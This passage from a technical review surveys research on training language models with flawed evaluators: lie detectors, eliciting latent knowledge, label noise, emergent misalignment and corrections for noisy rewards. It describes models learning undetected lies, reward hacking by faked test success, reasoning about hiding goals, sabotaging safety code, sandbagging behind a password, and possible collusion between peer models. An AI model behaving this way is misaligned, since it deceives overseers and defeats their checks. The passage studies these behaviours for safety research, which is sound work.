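Developers might try to protect raters by giving them a tool that flags suspicious answers. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested whether a policy trained this way becomes honest or learns to tell lies that the tool misses. They created about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a user's question, a truthful answer and a deceptive answer that contradicted the facts. Their lie detector was a probe on the original model's activations, trained on 5% of the examples, for which they assumed reliable labels.

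The detector influenced only the labels. The researchers simulated cheap labellers, but when the detector flagged a lie, a reliable labeller reviewed the answer. An undetected lie was worth 2 points, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. These values set the odds of choosing each answer in a pair, so the labellers preferred an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time. The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the preferences using either DPO or GRPO. With DPO, the model learned directly from the fixed pairs. With GRPO, it wrote new answers, which were scored by a reward model trained on the pairs.

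Cundy and Gleave call the share of lies that the detector catches its true positive rate. "Detection rate" is clearer here, since a detector that catches 70% of lies has an FPR of 30% when considered as a truth evaluator. If the detection rate is d, the average lie is worth

2 − 3d

which is more than the truth's 1 point only if d is below one third. A policy that couldn't tell which of its lies would pass should therefore become honest well before the detector catches half of them.

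GRPO needed a much better detector than DPO did. With GRPO, 93% of the trained policy's answers were deceptive at a detection rate of 57%, but only 8% were at a rate of 95%. The share dropped abruptly, and the paper gives different values between about 60% and 75% for the detection rate at which this happened. With DPO, the share changed gradually and was below 25% at realistic detection rates. For example, it was 15% at a detection rate of 82%.

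A detector can catch most lies but miss most lies of a particular kind. Suppose it catches only 10% of one kind, which makes up a tenth of all lies, and 75% of the rest. Its overall detection rate is 68.5%, and the average reward for a lie is about −0.06, far less than for the truth. But the average reward for a lie of the rarer kind is 1.7. GRPO keeps sampling new answers, so it can find such lies and make them common. DPO trains on only one fixed pair of answers per question, so it has less opportunity to do so. Cundy and Gleave say this difference in exploration likely explains their results, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

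The results also depended on the penalty for moving away from the starting model. In GRPO with a detection rate of about 70%, a strong penalty brought deception close to zero. With a weak penalty, about 90% of answers were lies that the detector missed. At a detection rate of 91%, the strength of the penalty made much less difference. In DPO, the penalty had no significant effect. The penalty could help in GRPO because the starting model was already mostly honest, so it might not help a model that starts out deceptive.

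Making a reward model better at predicting its labels can increase the harm done by mistakes in those labels. GRPO needed a detection rate of around 60% to produce a mostly honest policy with the ordinary reward model, but around 75% with one trained on the exact point values instead of the noisier preferences. This second reward model had learned more precisely which lies the labelling process rewarded.

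In a version of the scheme without review of flagged answers, every flag counted as a detected lie. Most policies were still honest at detection rates between 80% and 90%, but deception increased again above 90%. The detector could reach such high rates only by wrongly flagging more truthful answers, which then lost their reward. This result is preliminary and depends partly on a single run, but it is a reason to consider false alarms before raising the detection rate.

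The accuracy a detector needs therefore depends on how developers use its verdicts. A detector that caught 70% of lies was good enough for DPO, and for GRPO with a strong penalty for moving away from a trusted model, but not for GRPO with a weak penalty. Cundy and Gleave recommend a detection rate above 90%, a strong penalty, and training on fixed answers where possible. They also advise using a separate monitor, kept out of the labelling process, to check whether the policy has adapted to the detector.

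The exact thresholds probably won't apply elsewhere. They come from one dataset with simulated labellers that followed a fixed rule, while real raters choose in more complicated ways. The study also defines deception as contradicting facts supplied to the model, and such contradictions are much easier to judge than whether a claim about the world is true.

Larger models could shift the thresholds in either direction. Cundy and Gleave trained policies with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and found no clear trend. Detectors worked slightly better on larger models, but a larger reward model might need fewer examples to learn which lies the detector misses.

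## Does the model learn what is true or what the evaluator accepts?

The deceptive policies in Cundy and Gleave's experiments had learned which lies their detector missed, so part of what they learned was about the detector. This could happen with any evaluator, because a model can usually get its answers accepted either by saying what is true or by saying what the evaluator accepts. These two rules lead to different answers only where the evaluator is wrong, so a more accurate evaluator leaves fewer training examples that could distinguish them.

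### One wrong label

Scott Alexander's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) illustrates the problem with a question about what happens when you break a mirror. A developer trains a language model by marking "seven years of bad luck" wrong and "nothing, that's a superstition" right. Many rules fit these examples, including "call everything a superstition", which more varied questions would rule out. But if the developer marks one answer incorrectly and the model can tell, "tell the truth" no longer fits every example, while "say what the developer believes" still does. If the developer makes no mistakes, both rules fit every example, so the examples can't determine which one the model learns.

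Alexander was summarising *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center. The report describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond. One part, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after a series of actions. To forecast well, it has to represent what is happening in the room, including any tampering with the camera. The developers add a second part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train the reporter on situations that people understand well enough to label.

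Christiano and colleagues compare two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator puts what the predictor has inferred into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would conclude and gives that as its answer. If a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens, the translator reports a theft and the simulator reports that the diamond is safe. Both reporters match the human labels when the labels are right, but only the simulator matches the wrong ones, so training favours the simulator.

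For most of their report, Christiano and colleagues assume that the labels contain no mistakes. They think developers could probably reduce the error rate until the training set had no errors, and that a method that worked reliably without mistakes would probably tolerate a few. A mostly accurate evaluator doesn't meet the assumption of error-free labels.

### When it pays to learn the evaluator's mistakes

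A perfect fit always favours the second rule, but a model has to learn the evaluator's mistakes before it can reproduce them. A simplified calculation shows when this is worth it. Suppose a share e of N yes-or-no labels are wrong. A model that knows only the truth can't predict which ones, and this uncertainty costs it, in bits per label,

H(e) = −e · log₂ e − (1 − e) · log₂(1 − e)

A model that can predict the mistakes avoids this cost but has to store a description of them. If the description takes C bits, the second rule is the better explanation of the labels when

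N · H(e) > C

At an error rate of 5%, H is about 0.29 bits, so with 10,000 labels the evaluator's mistakes are worth learning if they can be described in less than about 2,900 bits, or roughly 360 characters of plain text. "Accept whatever most people believe" is far shorter. But if the mistakes follow no pattern, they can only be listed, which takes about N · H(e) bits, so learning them doesn't shorten the total description. The argument for the second rule therefore applies only to systematic errors. Collecting more labels from the same evaluator makes the problem worse, because with a million labels the description could be 100 times as long, and subtler patterns in its mistakes would become worth learning.

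Real training doesn't minimise this sum exactly, and the rule it finds may be a mixture, such as telling the truth except on a few topics where the evaluator is consistently wrong.

The calculation applies to models that have to predict labels, such as the reporter or a reward model. A policy only has to produce answers the evaluator accepts, so it matters which kind of error the evaluator makes. If the evaluator accepts every truth and some falsehoods, a policy that always answers truthfully already earns the full reward, and the second rule can't do better. If the evaluator also rejects 5% of truths, the truthful policy earns 0.95 on average, while a policy that gives falsehoods the evaluator accepts on those questions could earn 1. For a policy that can identify the truth, the incentive to answer falsely therefore comes from rejected truths, even though accepted falsehoods do more damage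 to a filtered training set. A policy that can't identify the truth can also gain from accepted falsehoods.

### Which rule is simpler

A training method that penalises complexity might favour the translator, because it requires only a mapping from the predictor's representations to human concepts, while the human simulator requires a whole model of how people draw conclusions. Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample in which the predictor represents the room in terms of low-level physics. Finding the diamond, or counting the people in the room, may then take a complicated translation, which grows more complicated as the predictor does. The difficulty of simulating a human stays the same, so for a large enough predictor the simulator could be simpler than the translator.

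They also consider penalising computation, which could favour the translator because it can reuse the predictor's existing conclusions, while the simulator has to compute a person's conclusions separately. This fails if the training questions are so easy that simulating a person takes little computation, but they consider it more promising than penalising complexity. The forum post *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* points out that simulating a human is only one way for the reporter to avoid translation. If translating is hard enough, the reporter may learn to compute answers directly from the predictor's inputs.

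Christiano and colleagues reject a method once they find a plausible case where it fails. So their counterexamples show that simplicity doesn't guarantee truthfulness, but they don't show how often relying on simplicity would fail.

A language model also starts with a great deal of knowledge about both what is true and what people believe. Alexander expects that a model which completes the mirror question with seven years of bad luck would call this a superstition if asked whether it is true. If so, the model doesn't have to learn either rule from scratch, and the outcome depends partly on which concept the training examples suggest. A list of corrected superstitions probably suggests the truth, though a set of answers that share one rater's peculiar opinions may suggest what that rater believes.

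### A hundred random labels for every correct one

Image classifiers provide some of the best-known evidence on how much mislabelling a neural network can tolerate. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks on a fixed set of correctly labelled images plus increasing numbers of randomly labelled ones, then tested the networks on correctly labelled images.

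| Images | Random labels per correct label | Accuracy of the best network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten categories) | 10 | 85% |
| ImageNet (pictures in many categories) | 5 | 70%, counting the top five guesses |

The result in the first row is possible because the correct label is still the most common one. For every 101 labels on pictures of a 3, one is certainly correct, and the 100 random ones include about 10 of each digit, including 3. So "3" gets about 11 labels and every other digit gets about 10. With enough pictures, the network can detect the difference.

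Learning from mostly random labels takes a lot of images. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, a network needed 2,000 correct labels when each came with 10 random ones, and 10,000 when each came with 50. Counting the random labels, the second case took 23 times as many examples for a signal 4.6 times weaker, which is close to what the 1/J² rule for random errors predicts.

In the main experiments, the same image appeared many times with different random labels, so the errors could average out. Rolnick and colleagues also tried giving the random labels to other images, each used only once, and got essentially the same results. So a network can overcome persistent errors too, provided they follow no pattern and it has many similar examples to learn from. Pictures of a 3 resemble each other, so correct labels on some of them help the network with a mislabelled one. Other examples help less with isolated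 facts. A network can't infer the year the Berlin Wall fell from correctly labelled dates of other events. This may be one reason why wrong answer keys did more harm in Zhu and Kang's experiments.

Rolnick and colleagues then biased the errors towards one wrong digit. They used 20 noisy labels per correct one. With unbiased noise, the right digit would get about 14% of the labels and each wrong digit about 10%. They raised the share of one wrong digit until it equalled that of the right one. Accuracy stayed close to its level under unbiased noise until the two shares were almost equal, and then it dropped. It made little difference whether networks often confuse that wrong digit with the right one.

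### What the experiment means for predictable human errors

Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", and that a powerful AI system that faithfully learned what raters reward would learn those errors too, with fatal results. In Zack Davis's fictional dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024), an optimistic character disputes this by citing the experiment by Rolnick and colleagues. If networks can ignore 100 wrong labels for each right one, even when the errors are biased towards a particular class, they don't seem to learn every error in their labels.

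John Wentworth replied that the experiment supports Yudkowsky. The right label was the most common one throughout, except at the end of the biased-noise test, where a wrong label was equally common. By his reading of the graph, accuracy there fell from nearly 90% to about 50%, as it would if the network were guessing between the two labels. He also explains the rest of the curve by how common each label was. If 20% of the pictures of a 1 are labeled "7", a network may learn to give "7" a probability of 20%, but it still answers "1" because the test counts only its most probable answer. Once "7" becomes the more common label, the network should answer "7" nearly every time.

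Another commenter objected that accuracy on ImageNet fell steadily as random labels were added, even though the correct label remained the most common. This was probably because there was too little data. When Rolnick and colleagues simulated training on MNIST with random labels that cancelled out perfectly, accuracy no longer fell as the noise increased.

In the experiment, even a strong bias did little harm while the wrong label remained less common than the right one, so Davis's character is right that a predictable error doesn't automatically dominate what a model learns. Wentworth is right about where this protection ends, although Rolnick and colleagues stopped at the point where the two labels were equally common, and they excluded errors chosen by an adversary. The experiment doesn't directly address whether learning raters' errors would be fatal, which depends on what the system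 does with those errors.

Raters can be accurate overall and still mislabel most questions about popular misconceptions. A network that can recognise such questions will learn the misconceptions there and the truth elsewhere. Language models also often sample their answers instead of always giving the most probable one. If a model that samples has learned to imitate labels that are wrong 20% of the time on some kind of question, it may answer those questions wrongly about 20% of the time.

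Language models may do better than these classifiers because pretraining gives them other information about what is true. A classifier trained from scratch learns what "7" means only from the labels, so if most pictures of a 1 are labeled "7", it has no way to learn that those labels are wrong.

### Strong models trained by weaker ones

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a strong model can use such information to outgrow a less capable evaluator. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those imperfect labels. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct labels, to find out how well it could have done. Their main measure was the performance gap recovered:

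(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − supervisor's accuracy)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70%, and the copy trained on correct labels 80%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that only imitated its supervisor would recover none of it.

On language tasks, GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was roughly as capable as the much older GPT-2. Adding a training term that favored GPT-4's own confident answers raised this to nearly 80%. Reward models, which predict human preferences, recovered only about 10% of the gap. That result is more worrying because predicting preferences is closer to what many real evaluators do than the language tasks were.

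The students also copied their supervisors' mistakes. In the discussion of Davis's dialogue, Wentworth used the published graphs to roughly estimate the errors of a student whose supervisor was right 60% of the time. The student disagreed with about 10% of the supervisor's correct answers, which made it wrong on 6% of all questions. It repeated about 70% of the supervisor's mistakes, which made it wrong on another 28%. He concluded that copied errors were already the main obstacle to better performance.

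That conclusion is too strong, as another commenter pointed out, because two models can independently miss the same hard question. If the student would have missed half of the questions the supervisor got wrong even after training on correct labels, those misses account for 20 of the 28 points, and copying explains only 8. Students also repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes as the difference in capability between the two grew. The gap recovered is a better measure because it compares the student's performance with what it could have achieved.

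Elsewhere in the paper, Burns and colleagues give stronger evidence for Wentworth's concern. When they made the supervisor's errors easy to predict, the strong model copied many of them. They also warn that human errors may be easier to imitate than a small model's, because language models learn from human writing. This is the same risk as the human simulator, and it means experiments with small models as supervisors may give better results than training on human judgements would.

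*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) suggests why a student model can outperform its supervisor. Suppose a student that scores 60% trains on labels from a supervisor that scores 70%, and then scores 75%. This is possible if the two have different knowledge, and the student learns some of the supervisor's while keeping some of its own. In tests with 12 pairs of open models on 15 language tasks, students gained more when their mistakes differed from the supervisor's. The study also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, so a current policy may learn less from a current evaluator than their accuracy suggests.

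*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) went further and removed the supervisor. Its method searches for labels that the model finds mutually consistent, then trains the model on them. On TruthfulQA and on judging solutions to school mathematics problems, this worked about as well as training on correct labels. It failed when the target was an arbitrary preference that the model had no reason to know about. So a language model can learn to answer with what is true with very little guidance when it already has the relevant concept and knowledge. This is less reassuring when the model's beliefs are wrong, because false beliefs can be consistent too.

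### Do rewarded falsehoods spread to other behaviour?

In the experiments so far, wrong labels at most taught the model to give wrong answers to similar questions. Since 2025, several studies have found that training on bad answers in one field can change a model's behaviour in others. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 pieces of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. This broader change didn't appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class, although the code was equally flawed.

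For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct and incorrect advice, mixed in different proportions, in fields such as health, law and car maintenance. The share of incorrect advice needed to produce broad misbehaviour ranged from roughly 25% to 75%, depending on the field. The researchers also found a pattern of activity in the model associated with morally questionable characters, which they called a toxic persona feature. It became more active in the misbehaving models, and artificially strengthening it produced misbehaviour. They interpret this to mean that incorrect advice teaches the model to act like the kind of character who would give it. Further training on a few hundred good answers largely reversed the misbehaviour.

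Other thresholds depend on what the researchers measured. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) also fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of correct and incorrect data. With 10% to 25% incorrect data, performance in the field the models were trained on fell sharply but moral behaviour did not, and the models needed at least 50% correct data to perform well consistently. *LLMs Learn to Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) tested whether open models stayed honest under pressure. Adding 1% of bad examples to an ordinary training set reduced honest behaviour by more than 20%. A model that gives no openly malicious answers may therefore still have become less accurate or less honest.

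Half or more of the answers to hard questions that a 95% accurate evaluator accepts may be false, which could put the training set in the range where OpenAI saw broad misbehaviour. But most of those falsehoods would be ordinary mistakes by the policy, while the researchers in these studies deliberately wrote or selected bad answers. If the spread of misbehaviour depends on what the answers suggest about the speaker, a wrong date that the model has learned as fact should do much less harm than dangerous medical advice that it can identify as wrong. I expect the worst effects where the evaluator rejects a true answer that the policy has already learned and rewards a false one in its place.

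In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied a model that could recognise its own cheating. They first taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tests, such as ending the program early with a code that signals success. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic, chosen because such tricks could pass their tests. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training, it began to behave worse on tests unrelated to cheating. It reasoned about hiding its goals, cooperated with malicious users, and attempted sabotage in 12% of cases when asked to work on code for safety research.

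Ordinary safety training on conversations made the model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved in tasks where it acted as an agent. Another remedy changed only the instructions during reinforcement learning. When the model was told that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated on nearly every task, but its broader misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. Like the result with insecure code written for a class, this suggests that how far misbehaviour spreads depends on how the model interprets the rewarded behaviour, as well as on how often the evaluator rewards it.

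The researchers told the model about the tricks in advance and picked tasks where the tricks worked, which limits what the study implies about truth evaluators. Accepting a wrong program that the model believes is correct is a different error from accepting a trick. The experiments with weak tests and wrong answer keys measured only whether the model's answers were correct, so they can't show whether such errors spread.

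### Honesty training that carries over

Good behaviour can spread as well. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, tested whether general training in honesty makes a model more honest in situations that the training didn't cover. They worked at Anthropic with models based on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Haiku 3.5, and used five settings in which the models often said things they apparently knew to be false:

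- answering multiple-choice questions wrongly when the user seemed to want the answer in order to cause harm;
- contradicting known facts under pressure, as in the MASK benchmark;
- giving weak answers to mathematics problems unless the prompt contained a password;
- following a coded instruction and denying knowledge of it;
- concealing a goal acquired in training.

The researchers had trained the models to behave this way in the last three settings. They wanted to imitate situations where people can't check the answers, so they allowed no training examples or labels that required knowledge of the five settings.

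The honesty data came from about 10,000 invented system prompts that told a model to deceive users, for example by playing down dangerous faults in a car. In some examples, a user asked whether the model had deceptive instructions, and the model admitted that it did. In others, the model misled the user and then confessed. Judging whether a confession was honest required no expert knowledge, because the deceptive instruction was in the prompt.

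Fine-tuning on this data raised the average honesty rate across the five settings from 27% to 52%. Adding a prompt that asked for complete honesty raised it to 65%. Training on unrelated code, instructions or web text had clearly less effect, so the gain didn't come only from the models forgetting how they had learned to lie.

Honesty varied widely around the average. With the best combination, it reached about 80% or more on the harmful questions, MASK and the coded instructions. On the concealed goal, honesty was 36% with fine-tuning and 10% with prompting. Wang and colleagues are also unsure how well that model knew its own goal.

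The password setting is the closest to training on an evaluator's mistakes. The researchers had trained the model to imitate a weaker model's solutions, including the wrong ones, whenever the password was missing. Honesty training and prompting recovered 58% of the unlocked model's performance, even though the honesty data contained no mathematics problems, so the model had evidently kept some ability to solve them. It is less clear that the model had been lying. Without the password, it called its wrong solutions wrong 77% of the time, but it also called correct solutions wrong 40% of the time.

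General honesty data may therefore help a model report what it knows after a flawed evaluator has rewarded it for saying something else. It can't supply a fact the model never learned or correct a falsehood the model has come to believe. Wang and colleagues applied their honesty training last, so the results don't show whether its effect would last through further training on the flawed evaluator's verdicts.

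They also tried to confine honesty to a special mode, which the user would switch on with a marker in the prompt. But training the model to be honest in the special mode made it more honest in its ordinary mode too, and it still sometimes lied in the special mode.

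## How can a flawed evaluator be corrected or checked during training?

Honesty training may help a model report what it knows, but it doesn't fix the evaluator's mistakes. Developers can also correct for those mistakes during training, and how they do so depends on the kind of error. An easy first test is to submit the same outputs to the evaluator several times. If its verdict on an output varies, some of its errors are random, and developers can correct for these using only the error rates. If the verdict never changes, repetition can't show whether it is right, and developers need another source of information.

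### Corrected rewards for random errors

With a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.10, true outputs earn 0.80 on average and false ones 0.10. A perfect evaluator would pay them 1 and 0. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai and colleagues restore those averages by replacing each reward r with

corrected reward = (r − FPR) / J

Here J is 0.70, so the reward is 0.90/0.70 = 1.29 for an accepted output and −0.10/0.70 = −0.14 for a rejected one. The average reward is then 0.80 × 1.29 − 0.20 × 0.14 = 1 for true outputs and 0.10 × 1.29 − 0.90 × 0.14 = 0 for false ones.

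This "backward correction" fixes the average rewards but doesn't identify individual mistakes, so a falsehood that the evaluator accepts still receives a reward of 1.29. It also doesn't reduce the number of samples training needs, because dividing by J enlarges the random fluctuations as much as the signal. If the TPR were 0.55 and the FPR 0.45, the corrected rewards would be 5.5 and −4.5, and a few mistaken verdicts could change the policy substantially.

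The "forward correction" requires only the TPR. It multiplies each output's effect on the weights by 1 − TPR if the evaluator accepts the output and by −TPR if it doesn't, which is +0.20 and −0.80 in the example. The multiplier averages 0.80 × 0.20 − 0.20 × 0.80 = 0 for true outputs and 0.10 × 0.20 − 0.90 × 0.80 = −0.70 for false ones. On average, training therefore lowers the probability of false outputs and has no direct effect on true ones. True outputs still become more common because the probabilities of all outputs must add up to 1.

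### Why ordinary GRPO cancels the correction

Both corrections only apply the same shift and rescaling to every reward, which GRPO removes when it standardises rewards within each group. If one answer in a group of eight is accepted, its advantage is about +2.65 whether the rewards for accepted and rejected answers are 1 and 0 or 1.29 and −0.14.

Cai and colleagues point this out and don't standardise the corrected values within the group. For the backward correction, they subtract the average corrected reward of the other answers and divide by a scale that doesn't depend on the current group. For the forward correction, they use the weights directly as advantages.

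In the backward correction, subtracting the other answers' average reward cancels the false positive rate, leaving the ordinary difference in reward divided by J. The corrected runs therefore differ from the uncorrected ones mainly in how they normalise rewards and in how much the rewards count relative to the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The main experiment compares an untrained model with models trained on correct rewards, noisy rewards and each of the two corrections. None of these five conditions changes only the normalisation, so it is hard to tell how much the error rates themselves contribute.

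The correction does survive standardisation when some rewards don't come from the evaluator, as with a fixed reward for "I don't know".

### Results of the corrections in mathematics

Cai and colleagues first tested an evaluator that randomly rejected 20% of correct answers and accepted 10% of wrong ones. Both corrections brought models close to the level they reached with correct rewards. In a harder test, the evaluator accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others. A fixed rule chose each verdict from the exact text of the solution, so any error was repeated whenever the same solution appeared. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved an average of 20.3% of problems across six test sets. That average fell to 17.6% after uncorrected training, but rose to 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward correction.

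The corrected scores are impressive, but the uncorrected one is suspiciously low. J was at least 0.35 for every format, so the theory of random error predicts that uncorrected training would help. The errors were persistent, but a policy rarely writes the same long solution twice, so most of them probably averaged out as random errors would. In another test, uncorrected noisy training cut Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on a set of school science questions from 73.9% to 43.9%, while both corrections kept it at about 74%. Such broad damage may mean that the uncorrected training was unstable and that the new normalisation fixed the instability.

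Cai and colleagues also tested the forward correction on the real mistakes of a rule-based mathematics checker. During training, they passed a random tenth of the answers the checker rejected to TinyV, a small language model that looks for wrongly rejected ones. They used the share TinyV overturned to keep updating their estimate of the checker's TPR. The table shows the average percentage of problems each model solved on the first attempt.

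| Model | No training | Checker alone | Checker and appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6 | 15.9 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The forward correction raised scores by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the checker alone. On a more lenient measure, whether at least one of eight attempts was correct, it helped two models and slightly hurt the other two. Appeals without the correction made three of the four models worse, perhaps because TinyV accepted some wrong answers.

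Neither correction removes a systematic error. Suppose the evaluator with the TPR of 0.80 always accepts falsehoods that come with an invented citation. Each such falsehood earns a corrected reward of 1.29, while a true answer earns 1 on average, so the policy still earns more reward by inventing citations. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend combining the correction with a better evaluator.

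### Audits of accepted outputs

The training record isn't enough to identify which accepted outputs are false, so correcting persistent errors takes new labels. Moya and colleagues get these labels by auditing some of the accepted outputs. In the simplest version of their method, they find the direction of weight change that would make the audited falsehoods more likely, then add a step in the opposite direction to each ordinary update.

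This step can also make truths less likely, because the same weights produce both. In the history course described earlier, for example, moving away from invented detail might make all the answers vaguer. Moya and colleagues avoid this with a second version, the projected correction. Write g for the direction that raises the acceptance rate fastest and h for the direction that does the same for the audited falsehoods. The update becomes

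g − λ · h′, where h′ = h − ((g · h) / |g|²) · g

Here λ is the strength of the correction, and h′ is the part of h that would not change the acceptance rate. The correction therefore only shifts probability among accepted outputs. If the evaluator accepts every truth, as Moya and colleagues assume, any probability that the accepted falsehoods lose goes to truths.

If the audits cover every accepted falsehood that the policy produces, these falsehoods become rarer when

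λ · |h′|² > g · h

The left side measures how strongly the correction discourages accepted falsehoods, and the right side measures how strongly the ordinary reward encourages them. If the reward keeps encouraging them, some may remain, but doubling λ halves the limit that Moya and colleagues derive for the eventual share of falsehoods.

Checking every accepted output would take a lot of work, but random audits can give corrections that point in the right direction on average. If the auditor checks one accepted output in four, each falsehood found counts four times. Rarer audits make this estimate noisier, so a single correction may point in the wrong direction.

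Moya and colleagues tested both versions on the digit task, in which the evaluator checks only the last two digits. The model began reinforcement learning with 30.5% correct answers and 39.1% accepted errors. The table shows averages over five runs per setting, measured on test prompts after 20 rounds.

| Accepted answers audited | Correct, simple version | Accepted errors, simple version | Correct, projected version | Accepted errors, projected version |
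|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary GRPO) | 2.2% | 97.2% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| 25% | 96.1% | 3.4% | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| 50% | 97.2% | 1.9% | 93.9% | 5.2% |
| 100% | 98.4% | 1.2% | 97.2% | 1.7% |

The projected version reached high accuracy sooner. With full auditing, it was 85.0% accurate after five rounds, compared with 65.6% for the simple version. But it was no more accurate by the end, so the simple version may be enough in practice.

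The results for partial auditing matter most, because a developer who can audit every accepted answer could use the auditor as the evaluator. At a 25% audit rate, the projected version needed about 72 audits per run of 320 answers. Both versions can also keep making corrections when the evaluator accepts every answer in a group, where ordinary GRPO provides no learning signal.

The task was easy to audit because the labels were exact and nearly all the accepted errors probably came from one habit, copying the hint. The model could therefore learn a lot about the other errors from one audited error, whereas finding a wrong date for one battle gives little information about other battles. In a separate simulation, Moya and colleagues audited a fixed set of possible outputs, and accepted errors stayed common when the set was small. Auditing accepted outputs also can't recover truths that the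 evaluator rejects. Recovering those requires checking rejected outputs, as the appeals to TinyV do.

### Peer prediction when nobody has reliable labels

For some questions, developers can't get reliable labels even for a small sample. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapts peer prediction, a method from economics for rewarding honest answers when nobody can check them.

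Several models, the participants, answer the same question. Another model, the expert, estimates the probability of participant B's answer, first without seeing participant A's answer and then after seeing it. A earns

log P(B's answer, given A's answer) − log P(B's answer)

and the scores add up over the participants and experts. If A's answer raises the probability of B's from 1% to 5%, A earns log 5, or about 1.6. If it lowers the probability to 0.5%, A loses about 0.7. Nobody judges whether A's answer is true. The idea is that the participants know about the same world, so an honest, informative answer from one should help predict the others. The expert can be much weaker than the participants, because it only has to predict what they write.

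The basic proof shows that no participant can expect to gain by lying if the others are honest. It assumes that participants and experts agree in advance on how likely each combination of answers is. Under that assumption, when A reports its real answer, the expert can draw the same conclusions about B as A would, and a false report can only make the expert's prediction worse.

Models trained on different data won't agree this closely. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty still approximately pays if the participants and experts are numerous and come from the same varied population. Their proof requires at least this many of each:

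(16c/ε) · log(c/ε + a/δ)

In this formula, a is the number of possible answers, ε is the most that a participant could gain by lying, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The constant c limits how strongly answers predict one another and how much the models' expectations differ. For c = 2, ε = 0.1, a = 4 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 1,500 participants and 1,500 experts. These numbers are enough for the guarantee to hold, though fewer may work in practice. The guarantee doesn't cover the training experiment, which used four participants and one expert.

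The participants in that experiment were copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of them instructed to deceive. The expert, SmolLM-135M, has only 135 million parameters. The questions came from a set of 37,079 covering subjects from mathematics to law. Qiu and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then used DPO to train it on 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers to the same question. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than using a 7-billion-parameter model as an ordinary judge.

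In further tests without training, the peer prediction scores identified deceptive models better as the participants grew larger relative to the expert. They still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the expert's size. Ordinary judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size.

This is good evidence that peer prediction can detect a deceptive minority, but weaker evidence that it makes models more truthful. The same training had little effect on Llama models that hadn't first learned to deceive. The proofs also concern honesty, so they don't rule out rewarding a mistake that most participants share. Suppose four models all answer honestly, but three say that humans use 10% of their brains and only the fourth gives the correct answer. The expert gives "10%" a probability of 75% at first, 80% after seeing another "10%", and 60% after seeing the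 correct answer. Each mistaken model then scores a total of −0.09 over the other three answers, while the correct model scores −0.67. Training on these scores would favour the misconception. A correct answer that also mentions the popular belief might score better, because it would help the expert predict the other answers.

The method could also fail if the participants deceive in the same way. Qiu and colleagues say their theorems don't cover collusion. Copies of one model could collude without communicating, because each update changes them all alike. If they drift towards the same stock phrases, each answer may greatly help an expert with fixed weights predict the others. The training experiment used DPO, which gives a model less chance to discover such a pattern than reinforcement learning does.

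### Several evaluators at once

Developers can combine the verdicts of several imperfect evaluators. Suppose three evaluators each have a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.05. The middle columns assume independent errors. The last column assumes that all three always accept popular misconceptions, which make up 3% of falsehoods, and that each independently accepts about 2% of the other falsehoods.

| Accept an output if | TPR | FPR, independent errors | FPR, shared misconceptions |
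|---|---|---|---|
| One chosen evaluator accepts it | 95% | 5% | 5% |
| At least two accept it | 99.3% | 0.7% | 3.1% |
| All three accept it | 85.7% | 0.01% | 3.0% |

Voting does not correct mistakes that the panel members share, as Evans and colleagues expected. Nearly all the falsehoods that pass the panel in the last column are popular misconceptions. Requiring all three members to agree suits filtering, but the lower TPR could lead a policy trained with reinforcement learning to decline too many questions.

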